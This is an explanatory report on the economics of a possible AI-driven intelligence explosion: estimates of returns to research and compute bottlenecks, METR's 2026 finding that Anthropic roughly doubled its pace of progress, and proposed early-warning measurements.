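Forethought explains diminishing returns with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

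The returns to research effort, r, express this as one number. Software doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so one doubling of software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so

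time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes 79 per cent as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 135 per cent as long. The table starts from a first doubling of 30 days, about what Forethought imagines for the moment when AI takes over the research.

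| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in days | Days to a 32-fold gain | Days to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 296 | about 1,600 |
| 1 | 100% | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 | 300 |
| 1.5 | 79% | 30, 24, 19, 15, 12 | 100 | 131 |
| 3 | 63% | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 73 | 80 |

Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought very roughly compares this to a year of today's progress from software, hardware and spending combined. The rows differ greatly only later, when the slowest case takes more than four years to reach a thousandfold gain and the others take less than a year. r cannot stay above one forever, because it has to fall as software approaches the best its hardware allows.

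The formula assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate some of one another's work, λ, which measures how much extra researchers add, falls below one. The exponent then becomes λ × (1/r − 1), so the length of the doublings changes more gradually from one to the next, but the dividing line stays at r = 1.

### What past research implies about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort, because nobody can observe it in a fully automated laboratory yet. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and got a central estimate for r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought collects similar estimates from other fields.

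| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is crude. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year.

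Forethought reasons that these estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and new abilities that efficiency does not capture, so it raises its range to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing, and a software-driven explosion would happen without that growth. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and the second changes the conclusion from an almost certain explosion to a possible one.

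*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published in each subfield. If they defined a subfield too narrowly, they left out people whose work also helped, and the estimate of r is wrong if the number of those people grew at a different rate from the number they counted. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise.

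Chan and colleagues describe several other biases. Growth in computing power probably pushes the estimates up, because some of the apparent gains from research depended on having more chips. Leaving out improvements made to models after training pushes the estimates down. The estimates also concern training efficiency, while the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on inference efficiency, and nobody knows whether r is similar for the two.

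### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how soon progress could become ten times faster. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, averages 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold after 8.5 doublings. The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the pace without full automation. The 8.5 doublings then take about 17 months in total, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

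The result requires AI to do all the research, r to stay at its historical level while software improves more than 300-fold, and neither compute nor data to limit progress. It also depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that crowding makes the gain less than twofold. If λ is one and r stays at the same average of about 1.4, each software doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If r is instead 1.2, the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's range, the speed-up takes about three years.

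However, the calculation starts from today's pace. If adding millions of AI researchers immediately shortened the first doubling from 4.5 months to one or two, as Forethought expects, every later doubling would also come sooner.

One experiment suggests that AI research effort may run into diminishing returns sooner than human effort does. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test of whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already spent a long time improving. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agent tested found its first improvements for much less, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result, which comes from a single run, suggests that a company gains little by spending ever more on one model's search for improvements. But a better model might find improvements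 the first one missed, and an intelligence explosion would involve a series of better models.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Estimates of r describe a laboratory that AI already runs. The test that Cunningham and colleagues propose also works for a partly automated one. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above one:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

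The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency relative to that of all research inputs combined. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and experiment compute, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at one. They base the last term on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute. Multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

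Their rough figure for recent years is 9 per cent per point, based on Anthropic staff reporting a fourfold productivity gain while Claude's score rose by 16 points. If the real gain was only twofold, each point added 4.4 per cent. Staff work is also only one input to research, so doubling it speeds up research less than doubling every input would. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

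The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Main training run, small models | 42% |
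| 2.5-fold | Main training run, largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Main training run, the figure used for the test | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All methods together | 14% |
| 10-fold | All methods together, a 2026 estimate | 7% |

The tenfold figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If that figure is right, even 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may recently have grown more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

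Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the middle term from company accounts. One extra index point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute, so its effect on research is that percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. For one point to add 15 per cent to a company's research effort, inference would have to take up half of its research spending at the top of that range, and all of it at the bottom. The range comes from combining two older studies of different tasks, so it may be far off. Still, a company that published its inference share would tell outsiders a lot about how close it is to the threshold.

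Two researchers who co-wrote the paper, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

### Accelerating at some things and not others

AI could pass the test while its progress sped up in only some areas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. For example, an AI could keep finding cheaper ways to train models, because a program can check each attempt, while its skill at managing a building site improved slowly for lack of data.

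Even if algorithms improve at an accelerating rate, an AI's broad capabilities will accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them. If each doubling of efficiency adds less to those capabilities than the last, the doublings have to come faster and faster just to keep broad progress steady. But an AI that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn on the job from very few examples, and its progress would then quickly extend to broad capabilities.

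The choice of measure can hide this difference. Ord points out that an AI's time horizon could become infinite without the AI being as intelligent as a person, because it would only need to be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. In the same way, a program's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100 per cent, even if it was making only a few errors before.

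### How many more researchers can the same chips support?

The analysis so far has assumed that the AI workforce can grow without limit on a fixed stock of chips. But AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if better thinking can't make up for a shortage of it, most of their extra effort is wasted.

The cap on the speed-up depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute. If each accounts for half of research spending at the start, and labour then becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, research speeds up by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) when σ is below one. When σ is one or more, there is no cap.

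| σ | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 512 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a value equivalent to σ = 0.83 and gets a cap of about 30. In this part of the table, a small error in σ changes the cap a great deal. At 0.7, unlimited AI labour would produce a large one-off improvement, while at 0.9 the cap would be so high that it would be hard to distinguish from no cap.

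Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past choices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from between 2014 and 2024 of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing power used. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company could substitute chips for people, the more its computing power per employee should have grown in response.

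In the first specification, the two inputs are labour and raw computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes, so if the price of computing power halved relative to wages, companies would use about six times as much of it per employee.

The second specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

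The results differ because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper. A single calculation cost much less in 2024 than in 2014, but an experiment near the size of the newest model cost more, even relative to researchers' rising salaries. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. Measured per calculation, computing got cheaper, so the growing share means companies were using it to replace other things, but measured per large experiment, it got more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without it.

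### Whether experiments must grow with the models

The right specification depends on what researchers need to learn from an experiment. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute for its final training run, and the rest for experiments a thousandth of that size, can run 9,000 experiments. If its software becomes twice as efficient and the experiments only have to produce a model of a fixed quality, each needs half as much compute, so the company can run 18,000. But if each experiment must still use a thousandth as much compute as the final run, and the final run still uses a tenth of the total, the number stays at 9,000 however efficient the software becomes.

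In the first case, better software provides both more researchers and more experiments, so an acceleration would not necessarily stop even if the two are strong complements. In the second case, experiments stay scarce. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would then require ideas to get so much easier to find as software improves that human researchers alone could have caused one. They consider this fairly implausible.

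AI researchers could also raise the limit by learning more from smaller tests. If they could learn as much from a test a ten-thousandth the size of a full run as they now learn from one a thousandth the size, the company in the example could run 90,000 experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A one-time improvement of this kind would raise the limit but not remove it. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which depends partly on research judgement.

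The evidence for either value of σ is weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but the ratio may well have changed. The assumption is especially damaging to the second specification, because it implies that the number of near-full-sized experiments never changed. That estimate therefore depends almost entirely on changes in staff numbers, and the staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees.

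Most of their robustness checks gave the same contrast. One check, which calculated the price of compute differently, lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. By the formula above, that value would still allow a nearly 300-fold speed-up, so in practice the check supports the first result more than the second.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

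Computing power could also limit progress if the best new methods work only on very large models. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested many past innovations and found that most of those that help equally at every scale brought only small gains. Together they improved efficiency less than tenfold, which is under 10 per cent of the total gain estimated for the largest models of 2025. Most of the gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The Transformer, for example, helps large models much more than small ones. According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), DeepSeek's most important innovations also worked best at scale.

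Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If compute is 100 and algorithm quality is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling algorithm quality raises capability to 10,000, but doubling it again adds nothing because there is not enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. After that, even a million AI researchers inventing better algorithms could not improve the company's models until it got more chips.

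This would also mean that historical estimates of r are too high for a world with fixed hardware. Each increase in computing power may have given researchers new, easily found ideas that worked only at the larger scale. If computing power stops growing, researchers have to keep looking for ideas at a scale they have already explored.

However, researchers may have found so many methods that suit large models because they expected to train larger ones. A company with fixed hardware would have strong reason to look for methods that work well at the size its hardware can train, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain undiscovered. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats the finding as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software-driven explosion, depending on one's other assumptions.

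Companies could test this by measuring the same innovations at several model sizes and publishing how much compute each one saves. It would be especially useful to know whether teams with a fixed amount of compute keep finding improvements or slow down after a year or two.

### The length of a training run

More chips allow more training runs at once, but a company still has to finish one generation of AI before it can use it to develop the next. Ord calls the time from one generation to the next the generation time. A large training run can take three months or more, and a company that needs a run that long for every generation can complete at most four generations a year.

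Progress can still be very fast at that rate. If the four generations improved efficiency by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16, efficiency would rise about a thousandfold over the year. The standard equations predict infinite improvement in a finite time whenever r is above one, but only because they assume that every improvement is put to use immediately.

Ord shows that even a generation time that shrinks towards zero may not be enough for infinite growth. Suppose the first generation takes 12 weeks. If each one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 weeks. But if the second takes a half of 12 weeks, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the generation time also approaches zero, but too slowly for the total to stay finite. The first ten generations take about 35 weeks, the first hundred 62 and the first thousand 90.

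In practice, the time between AI generations will presumably reach a minimum, so Ord expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to have several phases. At first, progress grows at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations falls and the growth rate rises. Once that time stops falling, growth settles at a much faster steady rate. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches a ceiling, which could be the limit of neural networks, of today's chips or of the available training data. This ceiling might be far below the greatest intelligence that is physically possible.

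Developers have several ways to shorten the time each model generation takes. They can improve an existing model without starting again, by giving it better tools or further training that takes days or weeks. They can also use efficiency gains to train new models faster. Forethought gives the example of a two-month run whose training methods become 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of three to finish in under three weeks and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model. A company in a fast-moving race would have a strong incentive to do this, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. It is unknown how much time these methods can save, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow an explosion.

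An observer in the middle of the second phase could not tell how it would end. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after fits both a curve that reaches infinity and one that keeps getting steeper but never does. Ord regards a measured elasticity above one as limited evidence, because it describes the present and the outcome depends on how the elasticity changes later. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. A generation time that stopped falling would be an early sign that the second phase was ending.

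Even a milder outcome would not necessarily be safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would take a year.

### What changed in November 2026

Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) reconsiders each stage of the feedback loop after METR reported how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Davidson became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

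The biggest change was in how much research labour a company gains from a better model. A moderate rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index had recently produced a large increase in useful labour. This is relevant to the middle term of the test by Cunningham and colleagues, and suggests that an average of 9 per cent per point understates the recent gain.

Davidson changed his mind less about whether extra labour can raise total research effort without extra compute. Progress had become about twice as fast with no matching acceleration in the supply of chips, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks (values of σ below about 0.5 in the table of caps above). Values between 0.5 and 0.9, which Davidson had always found the most plausible, are still possible, and with these compute would become a limit somewhat later. Progress might also still depend on methods that need ever larger models,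 although METR foresaw no bottlenecks.

Davidson only slightly changed his view of the last stage, in which research effort produces better models. Some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find for a while. Someone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration has to give reinforcement learning more weight as an explanation, and should then conclude that research effort yields more than previously thought. Under either explanation, one part of the loop is stronger than it seemed.

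Davidson's verdict, "Still could go either way", is more cautious than the AI Futures Project's. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if diminishing returns and scarce compute prevent any further acceleration.

To test the middle stage directly, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their results. This would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI agents, because the company can change the number of agents at will. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

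Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to reveal much, though. On the assumptions behind the table of caps, it speeds up progress by a factor of 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and 1.47 if σ is 2.58, a difference that a manager could easily miss when guessing. With ten times as many researchers, the factors are 1.8 and 4.6, so an experiment that gave some teams ten times as many agents and the same number of chips would distinguish the two cases much more clearly.

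## How much AI has already sped up AI research

Until a company runs an experiment like that, the most detailed evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

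METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of the team, but not all, held this view. A pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised METR.

### Where the factor of two comes from

The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased Anthropic models, dating each one from the day it became available to most employees.

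Adding the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change in pace more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
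|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only errors in each model's score. An index of this kind puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, and nobody knows exactly how far apart they belong. The harder the hardest tasks are relative to the rest, the more a model has improved when it starts to solve them. Different assumptions about this spacing give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

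The choice of baseline matters too, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025. If the company's normal pace was 20 per cent higher than METR measured, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with their models misleading. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which makes it hard to measure how much better each new model is.

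### How much of it is due to AI

A company's models can improve faster because it buys more chips, hires more people or finds a better training method. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used in each part of training, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had earlier suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusual amount of compute for Claude Mythos Preview, which would have made the jump temporary. That suggestion, which METR's finding counts against, was based partly on leaked information about a new and larger tier of models.

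Hiring is harder to rule out, and one Anthropic researcher called it probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share.

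If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8), which matches the AI Futures Project's estimate. If AI accounts for only half, the factor is about 1.4.

Anthropic redacted the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project. Anthropic also removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

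The redactions matter most for METR's findings about the future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments will soon stop the speed-up, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR also reported publicly that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

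### More chips for experiments

METR's finding is about the computing power used for training, but Anthropic could also have sped up research by giving its staff more chips for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers get more done, it has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments.

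Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule in its full form, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

If labour and compute both triple, progress goes three times as fast. Tripling labour alone would make it 1.8 times as fast and tripling compute alone 1.6 times, so labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 per cent of the 80 per cent that METR credits to AI gives AI labour a share of 44 per cent. Tadepalli also concludes that the share is below half.

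Whether to subtract the extra chips' contribution from the estimate of AI's effect depends on why Anthropic used them. If staff ran more experiments only because AI could now write the code for them, neither increase would have happened without AI, and METR's higher figure better measures what AI changed. The lower figure is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government limited experiment compute, which Tadepalli thinks the result favours.

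A company could also speed up capabilities research by moving chips away from safety work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published data on their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how the company allocates its computing power. The most striking change was in the share of work that AI completed with only high-level supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

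That 26 per cent share is too small to explain a doubling of progress by itself. If that work now took people no time and AI helped with nothing else, the staff would get about 1.35 times as much done, by Amdahl's law. Any larger uplift has to come from the other 74 per cent, where people still work closely with AI. The 26 per cent could contribute even less if it includes many jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

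Anthropic's estimates of its overall speedup are less clear. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic has a formal warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had crossed it.

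OpenAI's data show more activity at every stage of research. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter has risen since OpenAI began counting in January 2025 and reached a record in August 2026. Measured in hours, agents were still doing less work than people in June, but about three times as much by mid-August.

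More experiments should mean faster progress, but only if the extra ones are worth running. OpenAI also notes that the rise in experiments coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and a larger supply of computing power. Both would lead researchers to run more experiments, so a count of experiments cannot separate their effects. Tadepalli raises the same problem about Anthropic.

### Why staff estimates mislead

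Anthropic staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. They reported a median threefold gain in speed, meaning that the same tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The median gain in value, meaning how much more useful work a person delivers with AI, was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

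The two differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that AI does not speed up. In the other four hours, she uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her 44 hours by hand. All this work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report that AI doubled her speed. But if the dashboard is worth no more than another four hours of her important work, AI has not made her week's work more valuable.

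People also misjudge their own speed, as METR's 2025 trial of developers showed. In the 2026 survey, METR's employees, who know that result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking its employees' answers are closer to the truth, but the employees may be overcorrecting or doing work that suits AI less.

The largest claims held up worst. Seven people answered ten or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also weak, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

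Anthropic's earlier surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR now recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of their teams' work more accurately than the people doing it.

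A number such as "four times as productive" can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition, under which Anthropic would value its AI as much as having technical staff who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely.

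Cotra reaches a much higher figure by working backwards from METR's result. Progress depends on both better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts today's uplift at about 10.

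This is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the agreement only weakly supports the polls, because an uplift of 3.5 is enough under Greenblatt's rule, as Kwa (2026) applies it. If Anthropic has also increased its experiment compute faster than before, an even smaller uplift would be enough.

### A speed-up that came before the agents

Progress in AI has accelerated before without much help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

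In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI tested whether capabilities had accelerated by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking how well each predicted later ones. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Curves that keep getting steeper also did well on some measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It also could not tell which change in the models caused the acceleration, because developers had started spending more on inference at about the same time.

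The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applies this history to METR's result in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration was at OpenAI, which pulled ahead of its competitors, and Anthropic's models showed nothing similar at the time. Anthropic's break came in late 2025 and was about the same size, a sudden doubling with roughly steady progress before and after. Nobody credited coding agents with the first doubling, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The second may therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, which Anthropic got a year later.

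This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's guess about October 2026. If Anthropic has simply caught up with a training method, its progress should continue at the new pace and eventually slow as the method's easy gains run out. If AI labour is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as each model helps to build the next. OpenAI is a second test, because its agents now do far more hours of work than its staff. If agents cause large accelerations, OpenAI's progress should speed up again. It may be too early to see the effect, because the agents' hours overtook the staff's only after June.

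Tuning to benchmarks is another possible explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch's independent ones. One of METR's explanations for the figure of 1.4 depends on nearly the opposite, that Anthropic tunes its models less than other developers do. Testing models on tasks that no developer has seen would help show which is right.

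### Which capability produced the gain

The timing supports automated coding as a cause of the early acceleration. According to Kwa, code output per person at Anthropic had already reached 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, on the way to the eightfold rise of mid-2026. On Kwa's simplest assumptions, AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.3 in late 2025 and 1.8 by mid-2026. Coding could account for a modest part of the acceleration in late 2025 and most of it a few months later. METR reached roughly the same conclusion about AI as a whole. The researcher who now tries ideas that once took days to implement describes the same mechanism.

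AI began working independently on long projects too late to have started the acceleration. In March 2026, five months after Anthropic's progress sped up, AI was completing just 1 per cent of the company's research work with only high-level supervision. Independent work could have contributed much more by the autumn.

There is less evidence of research judgement by AI. Anthropic said in April that its gains were mostly in engineering, and even in October METR found no highly significant work done by AI alone on the most important parts of training. But a model can also improve a researcher's choices, for example by pointing out a flaw in a planned experiment, and none of the published measurements would detect this.

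The effect of cheaper inference is hard to separate from that of better models, because OpenAI's researchers began using far more inference as the agents improved. Robots made no visible contribution. If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the supply of chips mattered a good deal, though people still run the factories that make them.

METR published no figures for individual stages of model training, so outsiders cannot see where AI saved the most time. Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell which abilities saved the time, because each new model tends to improve at coding, long tasks and judgement together. A company could separate these abilities by restricting how its teams use the same model. One group might use it only to write code that a researcher had specified, a second might also let it run whole experiments unsupervised, and a third might let it choose which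 experiments to run. If every group had the same number of chips, the differences in their results would show how much each ability adds.

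## How tests could give warning in time

Experiments that separate the abilities would explain a speed-up a company has already had. To prepare for a larger one, companies and governments need some sign of it months in advance.

### What an early test has to do

An early test is useful only if its scores track the real speed of research, it stays hard enough to measure further gains, and someone runs it before the capability is widely used.

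The link between benchmark scores and research speed is the hardest to establish. If a new model scores 60 on a benchmark where the previous one scored 40, the gain matters only if teams using the new model get research results sooner. A company could check this by giving similar teams different models, as METR did with two Claude models on a single eight-hour task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw benchmark scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research, but not how far it still has to go.

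It is hard to meet all three conditions at once. Records of how researchers spend their days are a better guide to research speed than tests on fixed tasks, but they change only after people have started using a new AI ability. Developers can run the tests much earlier, even during training, but fixed tasks leave out much of what makes real projects hard.

Some newer tests cover more than coding. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with its Sunlight task, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. The *Vals RSI Index*, from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, scores how well a model does the research needed to build another language model. It compares the results with published work, people and other leading models.

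| Candidate | Best existing test or indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
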